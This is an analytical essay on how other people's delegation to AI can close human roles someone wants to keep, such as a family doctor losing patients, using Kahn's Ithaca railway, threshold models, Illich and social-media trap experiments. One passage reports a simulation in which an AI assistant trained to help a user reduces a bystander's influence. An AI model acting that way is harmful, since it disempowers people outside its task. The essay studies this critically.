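# How other people's use of AI can close the human roles someone wants to keep

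## Why individual choice may not protect a human role

Suppose a family doctor wants to keep practising medicine without AI, and no law or employer prevents her. But her patients are also free to choose, and they gradually move to an AI service that costs less and answers at midnight. Her refusal to use AI does not bring them back. If enough of them leave, she will have nobody to treat, even though she is still trained and licensed.

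Parts of this already exist. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month and with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Most of them haven't left their doctors. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) draws on a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 59% used it to prepare for a visit and 56% to follow one up. But 14% said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit, which is closer to what the doctor fears. The pollsters project that share to about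 14 million adults.

The empty waiting room is still a thought experiment. It isolates a question for people in paid work, the professions and politics who want to keep doing what AI could do for them. Can they keep their roles by limiting their own use of AI, or do those roles depend on what everyone else does?

The worry grew out of writing on gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these systems serve human interests tolerably well in part because they have always needed human labour and thought, as states have needed taxpayers and soldiers. They argue that competition will push firms and officials to drop that dependence once machines do the work better, and they think the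 result could be permanent and catastrophic. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, takes the thesis seriously in its own *Gradual disempowerment* but is very unsure how likely it is. One of the doubts it lists is that advanced AI might help people solve the problem. The doctor's problem is smaller and doesn't depend on the thesis being right, because one profession could lose its human practitioners while humanity as a whole stayed firmly in charge.

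Kulveit and colleagues write that "we may even reach a stage" at which people can engage with important parts of culture only through AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system, and at which no workable way of opting out remains. This guess is tentative and concerns access to culture rather than lost jobs. A person shut out in that way could get back in by using AI, whereas the doctor could buy every AI tool and still not be needed. Kulveit and colleagues come closer to her case when they predict that decision-makers who resist the pressure to cut human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

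### Terms

Delegation means handing a task or a decision to an AI system; full delegation leaves the person no part in it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use the word more narrowly, for cases where someone adopts an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. They say that evidence of delegation in this strong sense is still thin. Their definition suits their subject, the erosion of judgment, but it would miss much of what happens to the doctor. A patient who checks an AI's advice carefully and then cancels the appointment hasn't delegated in their sense, but the doctor still loses the visit.

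A role is a position, such as doctor, juror or maintainer of a piece of software, that exists because other people rely on whoever fills it. Reliance here covers needing a person's work, using it and responding to it. An activity is something a person can do whether or not anyone relies on it, such as proving a known theorem for pleasure. A doctor whose patients all leave can still read medical journals as an activity, but she can't practise medicine, because that role requires patients.

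An externality is an effect of one person's choice on other people for which the chooser neither pays nor is paid. Factory smoke is the textbook example, though the effect can also be good.

Finally, an individual setting lets each person choose how much AI does for them, and nobody restricts anyone else's choice. It can be a literal software setting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats the autonomy of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. It describes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Under individual settings, the doctor may choose to be an operator, or to use no AI at all, while her neighbour chooses to be an observer.

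### The case for letting each person choose

People want different things from AI, so any single rule would be wrong for many of them. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. On average, the workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after the researchers had prompted them to think about job loss and enjoyment. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health or professional matters, and those who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. Many were happy for AI to do much of the work as long as they kept the final say.

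These differences also appear within single workplaces. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers. One, a programmer for 25 years, called the change the end of an era. Another had expected to feel scared or bored by this point but felt excited, and decided that they had loved the results of writing code rather than the writing itself. One rule for everyone would fail one of these two people, but a setting that each person can choose can suit both.

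John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), is that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. By that principle, how someone gets a rash diagnosed seems clearly to be their own affair. AI developers reason similarly about their users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to shape its model Claude, says the model should treat people as "intelligent adults" who can decide what is good for them.

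The doctor's patients also have their own reasons for leaving. In the survey Raynes and Maese describe, 14% of recent users had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit. The share was 32% in households earning under $24,000 a year and 2% in those earning $180,000 or more. Keeping these people from using an AI service to preserve the doctor's vocation would put the burden on the poorest of them.

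Delegation also doesn't always hurt the people who abstain. In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent (2026)*, players without AI help benefited when their counterparts handed their bargaining to an AI. They earned an average surplus of 0.218, slightly more than the 0.201 earned by the players who had delegated.

People can protect parts of their work by limiting their own use of AI. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on interviews that an AI conducted with 1,250 professionals about their work. In the general sample of 1,000, 55% were anxious about what AI would do to their future, and a quarter of those had set limits on their own use. One educator, for example, always writes the lesson plans personally, a rule that works for as long as the educator has a class to teach.

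### What a role needs from other people

The trouble starts with the class. A teacher's rule about lesson plans governs what the teacher does, and it can't make anyone enrol. Roles can need at least five things that only other people can supply:

- Clients: a creative director told Anthropic that a product photographer who used to cost $2,000 a day no longer gets the director's business.
- Colleagues: an engineer at Anthropic now takes 80 to 90% of questions to Claude, as Anthropic reports, where teammates once answered them.
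- Learners who will take over: a senior engineer at the same company finds it sad that junior staff come with questions less often.
- An audience that responds: Kulveit and colleagues picture human creators pushed into niche markets as AI makes most entertainment.
- Signals that others still believe: a salesperson told Anthropic that colleagues think a little less of people whose emails read as AI-written.

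These are individual accounts, and the one about the audience is a forecast. About half of the staff Anthropic interviewed had seen no change in how their teams worked together, and the senior engineer who missed being asked questions also said that juniors now learn faster. A personal email keeps its value, and may even gain some, as long as readers can tell which messages a machine wrote. People who write their own emails lose out only when readers can no longer tell and begin to discount every message.

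The doctor needs patients, specialists who take her referrals, and trainees who will one day buy the practice, all at the same time. She can't control what any of these people do by deciding how she uses AI herself.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning goes like this.

1. People have a weighty interest in some roles.
2. Those roles exist only while enough other people rely on human work.
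3. Each delegation withdraws some of that reliance.
4. Past some point the role closes or becomes empty, even for people who never delegated anything.
5. The people who delegate don't bear that loss, and nobody asks them about it.

Individual settings do not secure each person's options, because they let people control only their own use of AI, while the survival of a human role depends on how everyone else uses it.

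The first premise, that people have an interest in keeping their roles, has some support. Professionals in the general sample that Anthropic interviewed wanted to keep the tasks that define their professional identity. But the surveys mostly measure which tasks people would like to do themselves, and someone can want to do a task without wanting others to need them for it. A doctor who loved only the puzzle of diagnosis, for example, could work through old cases at home and lose little. The premise applies to people who value their work partly because it is useful to others. Such people surely exist, but we can't tell from a preference score how much weight their interest should carry.

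The premise that roles need reliance is close to true by definition, and any dispute will be over how much reliance is "enough". The third premise is too strong, because some delegation doesn't replace human work. In the survey Raynes and Maese report, 16% of recent users had turned to AI because they couldn't get to a provider, so their use took no patients away from doctors. Employees at Anthropic estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would otherwise not have been done. The premise should cover only delegation that replaces human work someone would have used.

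Replacement can also be partial. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone. The doctor's first serious rival may then be a nearby doctor who uses AI to see more patients for less money. Those patients would still rely on human doctors, but on fewer of them, and not on the kind of practice she wanted to keep. She could adopt the same tools to compete, but that might save her income without saving the work she was trying to protect.

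A formal model roughly fits the fourth premise. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma (2026)* defines the benefit to each person of adopting AI as U(n) = P(n)/C + rn, where n is the number of adopters, P(n) the quality of what the AI route produces, C the cost of the process, and r the gain from doing as others do. Quality may rise at first, but beyond a critical number of adopters it falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to catch them. Adoption can continue anyway, since C stays low and rn keeps growing. Choices that are sensible for each person can therefore leave the group worse off. However, the harm in this model comes from bad output and affects the adopters too. The doctor's argument has to work even if the AI service is excellent and every patient who moves to it is better off.

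The fifth premise, that the loss falls on people outside the choice, has a closer parallel in computer science. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant moving around a grid where boxes could block the way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over what happened next, neither rewarding nor penalizing changes in the bystander's influence. They measured the bystander's loss as its influence alongside a reference assistant minus its influence alongside the trained one. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions.

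The bystander on the grid is only partly like the doctor. The bystander is harmed because the assistant gets in the way, and Yang and colleagues found that the amount of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective, so a better-designed assistant might prevent it. The doctor's loss is that her patients no longer need her, though nobody gets in her way, and no redesign of the AI service can remove that loss while leaving her patients free to go and glad that they went.

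Even if all five premises hold, they don't by themselves show that anyone may be restricted. People constantly impose uncompensated losses on one another, for example by switching cafés or giving up poetry, and Mill thought that losers in fair competition had no right to be protected from it. A case for restriction could add that the doctor has some claim to her patients' reliance on her, though this sounds odd when stated so plainly. It could instead add that the patients want human doctors to remain available, and that each patient, choosing alone, helps bring about an outcome most of them would have voted against.

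## How separate choices close an option that people wanted

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called this kind of outcome "the tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, in upstate New York. The train ran in all weather and all seasons, and Kahn considered it the only reliable way in or out. But many travellers flew, drove or took the bus when conditions were good, and used the train only when they were bad. The fares didn't cover the cost of the service, so the railway company ended it.

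Nobody in Ithaca had chosen to lose the train. Each traveller had only chosen how to make one trip, and could reasonably assume that the train would still be running next week. The company had to decide whether to run passenger trains there at all, a much larger decision that Kahn called "virtually all-or-nothing and once-and-for-all". It had to judge by ticket sales, but people who were glad on fine days to know the train was there paid nothing for that assurance.

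Kahn proposed asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the train. If the amount was more than they had been spending on fares, he argued, the market had failed them to that extent. Kahn was confident that it was more, but his evidence was his own introspection. The test is also a little too easy to pass, because pledges above past fares would show only that residents valued the train more than ticket sales suggested. Keeping it would have made sense only if the pledges also covered its costs.

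The ecologist William Odum later applied the idea to the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Almost half of them disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate decisions to convert small tracts, though nobody had planned the overall loss. A drained marsh is harder to restore than a closed railway, which can run again if money becomes available. A closed medical practice is probably in between, since the building can reopen but the doctor may have retired.

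The family doctor's position is much like the railway's. An AI service could handle rashes and repeat prescriptions and leave her the difficult cases. Her patients may badly want her there for a frightening diagnosis in ten years and still have no reason to pay her anything this year.

### A practice with 1,000 patients

Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients and needs 600 to stay open. Each patient who switches to an AI service saves fees and waiting time worth $100 a year. If the practice closes, each of the 1,000 loses something worth $200 a year, including those who switched, because they also liked having a doctor to fall back on.

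A patient deciding alone closes the practice by switching only if exactly 400 others leave. If she thinks every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the chance of that is one in a thousand. Her own expected loss from switching is then 20 cents, and her gain is $100. So she switches, and so does everyone else. Together they gain $100,000 and lose $200,000. If only 400 had switched, they would have gained $40,000 and lost nothing.

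The 20 cents leaves out the other patients' losses. There is a one in a thousand chance that her leaving closes the practice, which would cost the whole group $200,000. The expected cost to everyone is therefore $200, twice her gain. The $200 applies only if she doesn't know whether her leaving will close the practice. If she knew that it would stay open without her, or that it would close even if she stayed, her leaving would cost nobody anything.

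Suppose exactly 400 patients have left and everyone can see the count. Each of the remaining 600 would gain $100 but lose $200 by leaving, so each has a selfish reason to stay. The good outcome can then hold, at least for a while. But patients don't normally know how many others a practice has lost, and one family moving away would be enough to end the good outcome. It also requires 600 people to go without a benefit that the other 400 enjoy.

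The analysis so far assumed a loss of $200 per patient. The conclusion changes when the loss is smaller. This table shows the group's total gain or loss per year.

| Loss to each patient if the practice closes | Nobody switches | 400 switch | All 1,000 switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | +$40,000 | −$100,000 |
| $80 | $0 | +$40,000 | +$20,000 |
| $40 | $0 | +$40,000 | +$60,000 |

Below $60 per patient, closure is the best of these outcomes. Between $60 and $100, the patients end up better off than before the AI service arrived, so they might well tell a pollster, with good reason, that they were happy with the change. But they are worse off than if 400 had switched and the rest had stayed. Above $100, they are worse off when everyone switches than when nobody does.

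In all three rows, each patient reasons the same way and the practice closes. The mechanism alone therefore doesn't show that people delegated too much. To show that, someone also has to find out how much the patients lose.

How the loss is spread also matters. Suppose that switching saves each patient $100, but the closure costs 950 healthy patients $50 each and 50 chronically ill patients $2,000 each. If everyone switches, each healthy patient gains $50 and each ill patient loses $1,900. In a vote between everyone switching and nobody switching, switching would win by 950 to 50, even though it would leave the group $47,500 worse off overall. An outcome can therefore cost the group more than it gains without most members voting against it. Kahn's pledges address the group's net loss, not how a majority would vote.

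These sums leave out the doctor. With a loss of $40 per patient, closure is $20,000 a year better than the outcome in which 400 patients switch. Counting the doctor would reverse that result if keeping her practice were worth over $20,000 a year more to her than the income she could earn elsewhere. People disagree about whether her loss should count, since people lose customers to competitors every day.

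### Tipping and stranding

These 1,000 patients ignore one another's choices. Real patients might wait to see what their neighbours do, and in the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the effects of this behaviour. The practice has a threshold of 600, the number of patients who must still rely on it. In Schelling and Granovetter's work, each person also has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

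Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. One person will riot unprompted, another will riot once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the next follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one companion is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. Any survey of their attitudes would show that the two crowds are almost identical, even though everyone riots in one and only one person does in the other.

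The same could be true of two medical practices. Most surveys measure average attitudes to AI, and we can't predict from those which practice will lose its patients. An empty waiting room also doesn't prove that most patients were keen to leave, because many may have left only after seeing others go.

Schelling also described a seminar that starts with eager members and dies out as attendance falls, although many of them would have kept coming if enough others had. Each absence makes the seminar a little worse for those who still attend. A practice could decline in a similar way. If the first 200 patients leave, it might drop its evening hours, and the patients who depended on those hours would leave next. So 800 patients may not be enough to keep the practice going, even if 600 would cover the rent.

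Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied a related loss in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986). Some products, such as telephones, are worth more to each user when more people use them. When a new and incompatible technology arrives, newcomers who choose it don't join the old network. People who stay on the old network keep what they bought, but they have fewer people to connect with, and others are less likely to keep making parts or programs for the old technology. Farrell and Saloner call these users stranded. The newcomers have no reason to consider that loss.

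Farrell and Saloner also showed that people can switch too slowly. The first people to try a better technology have hardly anyone to share it with, so everyone may stay with the worse one while waiting for someone else to go first. Stranding is therefore no general reason to think that people switch too fast.

It fits the doctor's colleagues better than her patients. A patient gets much the same care whether the practice has 700 patients or 900. But a doctor who works without AI needs specialists who will take her phone calls and laboratories that accept her forms. Each one that switches to an AI system leaves her with fewer. She would be a hold-out, someone who goes on doing or using human work while others delegate, and holding out would get harder even though no one had acted against her.

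### When the surroundings change

More generous pledges might have saved the Ithaca train. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for a kind of loss that is much harder to prevent with money. Cars have a radical monopoly when they have become the only practical way to get around, even if no single company sells them all.

Drivers need wide roads and parking, so planners provide them. Shops and workplaces move to where the parking is, and distances grow until a person can no longer do a day's errands on foot. This happens even though people can walk as well as before and walking has no supplier that could go bankrupt. Illich called this a radical monopoly, which he wrote "exists where a major tool rules out natural competence."

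The Ithaca traveller lost one supplier, the railway, while the rest of the town stayed roughly the same. Somebody willing to cover the railway's losses could have brought the train back, but paying people to walk wouldn't bring the shops any closer. Hold-outs face the same difference. A practice can stay open if 600 patients remain loyal to it, but that many loyal walkers still can't shorten a road, though they might persuade a shop to open nearby.

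AI could create a radical monopoly in medicine if insurers accepted claims only in a form that AI systems produce, and if patients' records ran to thousands of pages because software wrote them for other software to read. No human could get through such a record in a fifteen-minute appointment, so a doctor could have a full waiting room and still be unable to practise unaided. This would be a deeper loss than the empty waiting room, because even her patients' loyalty wouldn't help. The scenario is conjecture, but it is close to the guess by Kulveit and colleagues that people may one day reach parts of their culture only through AI.

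Illich's idea is hard to test because *Energy and Equity* says that the damage begins "beyond some point", and cities vary in how far a person can get without a car. The idea is also awkward for the doctor to rely on, since modern medicine was one of Illich's own examples. He thought the role she wants to keep had already closed some others, because professional doctors had crowded out the care people once found elsewhere, much as schools had made anyone who learned outside a classroom count as uneducated.

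### Products that their own users would rather not have

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* models how the gain from doing as others do can keep people adopting AI even as their results get worse. It also treats the choice between checking an AI's output and accepting it unchecked as a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by accepting, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse when all accept than when all check. Someone who checks while others accept does worst of all, which pushes careful users to accept too.

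The paper allows for other outcomes. A minority might keep checking, or institutions might demand evidence of where a piece of work came from. But the paper presents only a model, and it doesn't estimate r or the number of adopters at which quality starts to fall.

The model also leaves open whether adopters end up worse off. If the benefit to each person rises as more people adopt, adopters are doing better in the model's accounting, even though their results are getting worse. They are worse off only if part of rn is relief from a penalty that other people's adoption created. For example, a lawyer might buy an AI tool because opponents now send ten times as many letters. The tool is worth a lot to the lawyer, who would still prefer that nobody had one.

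To measure that difference for social media, the economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments with US college students in the summer of 2023 (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025). The main samples, listed in the appendix, included 371 TikTok users, 336 TikTok non-users, 235 Instagram users and 25 Instagram non-users. For comparison, another 272 students answered the same questions about map apps such as Google Maps.

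Each user put a price on three things, all lasting four weeks:

- quitting the platform alone, while everyone else on campus carried on;
- quitting when the researchers had offered the other participating students money to quit too;
- having every participating student's account switched off, their own included.

For the first two, a computer would draw an offer at random, and a student would get it only if it was higher than the lowest sum they had said they would accept. A student who overstated that sum could therefore miss out on a deal they wanted. For the last, students could also say they would give up money to make the switch-off happen. The researchers promised that the others would receive just enough to make up for losing their accounts, so that nobody had to feel guilty about choosing the switch-off.

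The table gives the average payment that users wanted. A minus sign means that they would have paid.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Map apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| To quit when others had offers to quit too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| To have everyone switched off | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to give up the app alone, but would have paid $24 to have everyone give it up, themselves included. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product but would be better off if nobody used it.

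To write the definition in symbols, let u(1, X) be what a student gets from using the app when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) what the student gets from not using it. The price of quitting alone is u(1, X) − u(0, X). The price of a general switch-off is u(1, X) − u(0, 0), where u(0, 0), the value when nobody has the app, is set to zero. The price of quitting alone can be positive while the price of a general switch-off is negative only if u(0, X) is below zero, which means that other people's use harms those who abstain. The TikTok averages, $55 for quitting alone and −$24 for a general switch-off, imply a harm of about $79 over four weeks. Students who actually didn't use TikTok would have paid an average of $65 to have it switched off for the others, which is fairly close to that estimate.

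The Instagram result is weaker. Its average of −$6 is within sampling error of zero, and the median user valued keeping the platform at $10. Students also valued map apps $32 less when everyone would lose them than when they would quit alone, though hardly anyone feels left out because other people use maps. Some students may simply dislike big technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. The same drop for Instagram was $53, so only about $21 of it seems specific to the platform.

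In the November 2024 revision of the study, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users chose to have everyone's accounts switched off when no money was offered either way. Asked hypothetically whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The two measures rank the platforms in opposite order, so it seems unwise to rely on any one percentage, but both suggest that many users would rather be without the platform.

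No university's students ever left the platforms together, because the researchers needed to recruit two-thirds of them and never did. Students in the later wave had put the chance of success at about 45%. The sample was also partly self-selected, since only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to join, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

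### How much of this applies to AI

Patients' willingness to use AI services is good evidence that each of them prefers using one, given what everyone else is doing, but it doesn't show that they prefer a world in which everyone uses one. For example, a patient whose local practice has closed may value the AI service very highly because there is nothing else.

The second row of the table also applies to the patients. Even when others had offers to quit, about 70% of the users still wanted to be paid to quit themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that coordinating people might not be enough to get them out of the trap, because each would be tempted to return. Patients who had all agreed to stay with their doctor would face the same temptation, since each could still gain $100 by leaving.

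But social media and medical AI cause harm in different ways. TikTok hurts people who don't use it mainly by leaving them out. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as a reason for staying. People are unlikely to feel left out because their neighbours ask an AI for medical advice. In this respect a medical AI seems more like a map app, which 69% of reluctant users kept because it was useful, and which users on average wanted to continue to exist. The doctor's patients may not want to abolish AI. Most might like to have both AI and the doctor, but the social media experiments didn't offer an option like that.

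The students were also all consumers. The experiments did not measure what people like the doctor, or creators who make a living on TikTok, lose when others stop relying on their work.

Fear of being left behind seems to fit better where AI gives people an edge over one another, as it can in school or in job applications. Companies can make that fear worse. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm can raise demand without improving its product by making life harder for people who don't use it, for example through features that widen the gap between account holders and everyone else. A clinic that answered patients' AI agents at once and left human callers on hold would have a similar effect. This is one way Illich's change of surroundings could come about by design.

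### Parents and AI for schoolwork

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, by Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, reports a closely related experiment on AI with about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The parents said how much they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their child's education. They gave a separate price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers then carried out the deal using the price for the situation closest to the truth, so the answers had real consequences.

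The amount parents would pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers who used AI. It was more than 60% higher at the highest share than at the lowest. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a release from the German research cluster that took part, puts the total rise at about $11.

Parents may have taken other families' use as a sign that the product was good. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, the study's 2025 working paper, reports a test of this explanation in which some parents were told that 40% of teenagers used AI and others that 80% did. The higher number didn't noticeably improve parents' opinion of the product or make AI skills seem more important to them. Social pressure is therefore the likelier explanation, though this follow-up test was smaller than the main experiments.

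The researchers also told some parents about an earlier field experiment, in which high school students who had practised with unrestricted AI did nearly 20% worse in mathematics once they had to work without it. These parents became clearly more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but they were willing to pay almost exactly as much for it as before. However, 57% of them said they would prefer that no student used AI, compared with 44% of the parents who had heard only about its benefits.

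Some parents therefore wanted a ban but let their own child use AI. When the researchers asked why, about a fifth mentioned the risk of falling behind, the most common kind of answer. "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers," one wrote.

This is the clearest sign so far that AI can pull people in the way the TikTok experiment describes, but it is weaker evidence of a trap. The question about a ban was an ordinary survey question with no money attached, so parents did not have to say how much a school without AI was worth to them. Also, only 44% of parents wanted a ban before they heard about the risks.

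The experiment also measures only the pressure to start using AI, which is half of the doctor's problem. No teacher in it lost a class, and no parent had to choose between using an AI tutor and keeping a human one in business. To study her case, researchers would have to put Kahn's question to her patients with real money at stake, asking how much they would pay each year to keep the practice open if 300 of their neighbours had already left.

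## How this loss differs from ordinary competition

Asking patients what they would pay still leaves out the doctor's loss, and many economists would say that loss should be left out. Better products often take away someone's livelihood. Office workers who learned to type for themselves put typists out of work, and hardly anyone thinks the office workers should have paid a tax for it. It isn't obvious why patients who find a better way to get a diagnosis should be treated differently.

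Mill gave the classic version of this objection near the start of the last chapter of *On Liberty*. He wrote that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. He thought it better for everyone that people pursue their aims anyway, so "society admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared this kind of suffering. He thought society should interfere only when someone wins by fraud, treachery or force.

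Mill defends competition because it has good results. He calls trade "a social act", which society may in principle control, and he defends free trade because it gives buyers cheap and good products. This defence wouldn't cover a kind of competition that left people worse off overall. But Mill also thinks that rules making a product hard to obtain infringe the buyer's liberty. So the doctor may have a fair answer to the company that sells the AI service but none to her patients.

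Mill's example also differs from hers because when a candidate fails an examination, somebody else gets the post, whereas the doctor's post may disappear. Mill discussed losses like that in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), where he called workers displaced by machinery a most legitimate object of the legislator's care. But he mainly wanted governments to relieve their hardship, and would have slowed the spread of machines only if it was fast enough to reduce the money available to pay workers in general.

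### Losses that are somebody else's gain

Economists reach a similar conclusion by asking who gains what a competitor loses. Suppose a second doctor opens a practice across the street and the price of a visit falls from $50 to $40. The first doctor loses $10 on each visit, and the patient gains the same $10. This is a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through prices.

Factory smoke is a real externality, also called a "technological" one. When soot lands on a laundry's clean sheets, the laundry has to wash them again, and the factory doesn't gain the hours that the laundry loses. Economists usually want to tax this kind of effect.

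Economists took some time to distinguish costs to society from transfers between people. Early in the twentieth century, Arthur Pigou noticed that a person who buys an extra pair of shoes can push up the price for every other buyer. He counted the other buyers' extra spending as a cost to society and proposed a tax. His critics replied that shoemakers receive that money, so it is only a transfer.

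Liebowitz and Margolis (1994), in *Network Externality*, applied this old argument to products that become more valuable as more people use them. They argue that many of the supposed externalities are "merely pecuniary", or that owners and users can deal with them privately. In a companion paper, they argue that if software gets cheaper because more people own the same kind of computer, the benefit reaches those people through a price. Either that benefit is a transfer or something has gone wrong in the software market, and subsidizing computers would be the wrong remedy.

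Suppose a doctor declines to use AI while her colleagues adopt it, and her laboratory starts charging more for paper forms because few other doctors still send them. Farrell and Saloner would call her stranded. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether the laboratory is only passing on the true cost of handling paper. If so, her bill is higher, but there is no market failure.

They also think people can often solve the problem when one user affects another directly. A family that wants to exchange videotapes with the grandparents can persuade them to buy a compatible machine. The owner of a telephone network can charge newcomers less than it costs to serve them, because each newcomer makes the network worth more to everyone else. But the companion paper notes two exceptions that matter for human roles. It allows that some networks, such as the speakers of English, have no possible owner, and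 it traces many of the failures in other economists' models to large fixed costs.

### Services that cannot shrink gradually

Typing did not have this problem. A firm could gradually cut its typists from ten to one, and an author who still wanted a typed manuscript could hire somebody for an afternoon. Suppose a firm replaced a typist earning $30,000 a year with software costing $5,000, and the typist found other work at $22,000. The firm gained $25,000 and the typist lost $8,000, so the total rose by $17,000, though one may well think the firm should have shared its gain. On income alone, the objection from ordinary competition succeeds here.

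A village shop can't shrink in proportion to the number of customers it has left. Suppose a shop in a village of 100 households costs $15,000 a year to run, not counting stock. After a supermarket opens in the next town, having the shop is worth only $100 a year to each of the 80 households with cars, but $700 to each of the 20 without. If the shop charges every household $100 a year above the cost of the goods, it takes in $10,000. If it charges $700, only the households without cars pay, and it takes in $14,000. No single price covers the $15,000, so the shop closes, even though it was worth $22,000 a year to the village.

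The supermarket gains some sales, but households without cars lose a shop within walking distance and nobody gains one in return, so the loss is more than a transfer. The same applies to the medical practice with a threshold of 600 patients.

However, a fixed cost alone doesn't show that a closure is a mistake. If the shop were worth only $300 to each household without a car, its total value would be $14,000, and the village would be better off spending the $15,000 on something else, such as lifts to the supermarket. Villagers can also take ownership of the shop, as Liebowitz and Margolis would suggest. Hundreds of British villages run their own shops, and residents buy shares that earn little money but help keep the shop open.

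### Paying for something one may never use

Some people who value the shop rarely go there, but they want it to be open the week the road floods or the car breaks down. The economist Burton Weisbrod called this option demand in 1964, two years before Kahn made a similar point about the Ithaca train. His example was a national park, where entrance fees collect nothing from people who would pay to keep the option of visiting but may never go. Weisbrod thought option demand mattered most for services, such as hospitals, that people buy rarely and unpredictably and that would be expensive or impossible to restart.

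Economists then argued for years about how much the option is worth. If someone has a 10% chance of wanting a visit that would be worth $500 more to them than the fee, their expected benefit is $50. In 1972 Richard Schmalensee showed that they might pay more or less than $50 to guarantee that they could visit, depending on how much they would miss the money if they wanted the visit and if they didn't. So option demand doesn't always add a premium to the expected benefit, but a service that collects only from its visitors still gets nothing from the people who stay away.

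Sometimes a seller can create the missing market. Some American doctors charge a monthly membership fee whether or not the patient comes in, which amounts to selling the option of a visit. But people would rather wait to join until they fall ill, so a doctor must either let them, and have few members, or turn sick people away.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, also points out that ordinary price effects can be inefficient when people can't insure themselves. Nobody sells insurance against a profession becoming obsolete, so this might apply even to the typist. To show that it does, an economist has to describe a feasible alternative that would leave people better off, and Bayraktar doesn't attempt this.

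A market can be missing because some of the people who would value an option haven't been born yet. Ned Maddrell, the last native speaker of Manx, died in 1974. Enthusiasts have since revived the language, and children on the Isle of Man can attend a primary school that teaches in it. Some of their great-grandparents had stopped speaking Manx at home because English offered better prospects, and no seller could have asked the future children what Manx was worth to them. The revival also shows that closing an option isn't always final, though it depended on people who had recorded and studied the old speakers while they were alive.

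### Being needed

Marie Smith Jones was the last native speaker of Eyak, a language of southern Alaska. After her sister died in the 1990s, she had almost nobody to speak it with. Her loss had little to do with income. Each family that raised its children in English left the remaining Eyak speakers with fewer people to talk to in the future. Because this effect was direct and didn't come through a change in prices, it is a real externality by the strictest definition.

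Coercion also complicates Jones's case. Schools in Alaska punished children for speaking their own languages, and Mill's rule about fair competition never covered force. Some of our sense that Jones was wronged may come from that history. If every family had switched to English freely, each would still have imposed a loss on the remaining speakers, but the children's gains might have been larger than that loss.

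The doctor's wish to be needed is harder to classify, because economists have a good reply to it. People who love their work can accept less money for it, as many musicians do. Suppose practising is worth $30,000 a year more to the doctor than anything else she could do. She could then offer each of her 600 patients a $50 discount. If each patient would save $100 by leaving, they would still leave, and their total gain of $60,000 would exceed her loss. On this view, the discount she could offer already reflects how much she values being needed, and it is too small to keep them.

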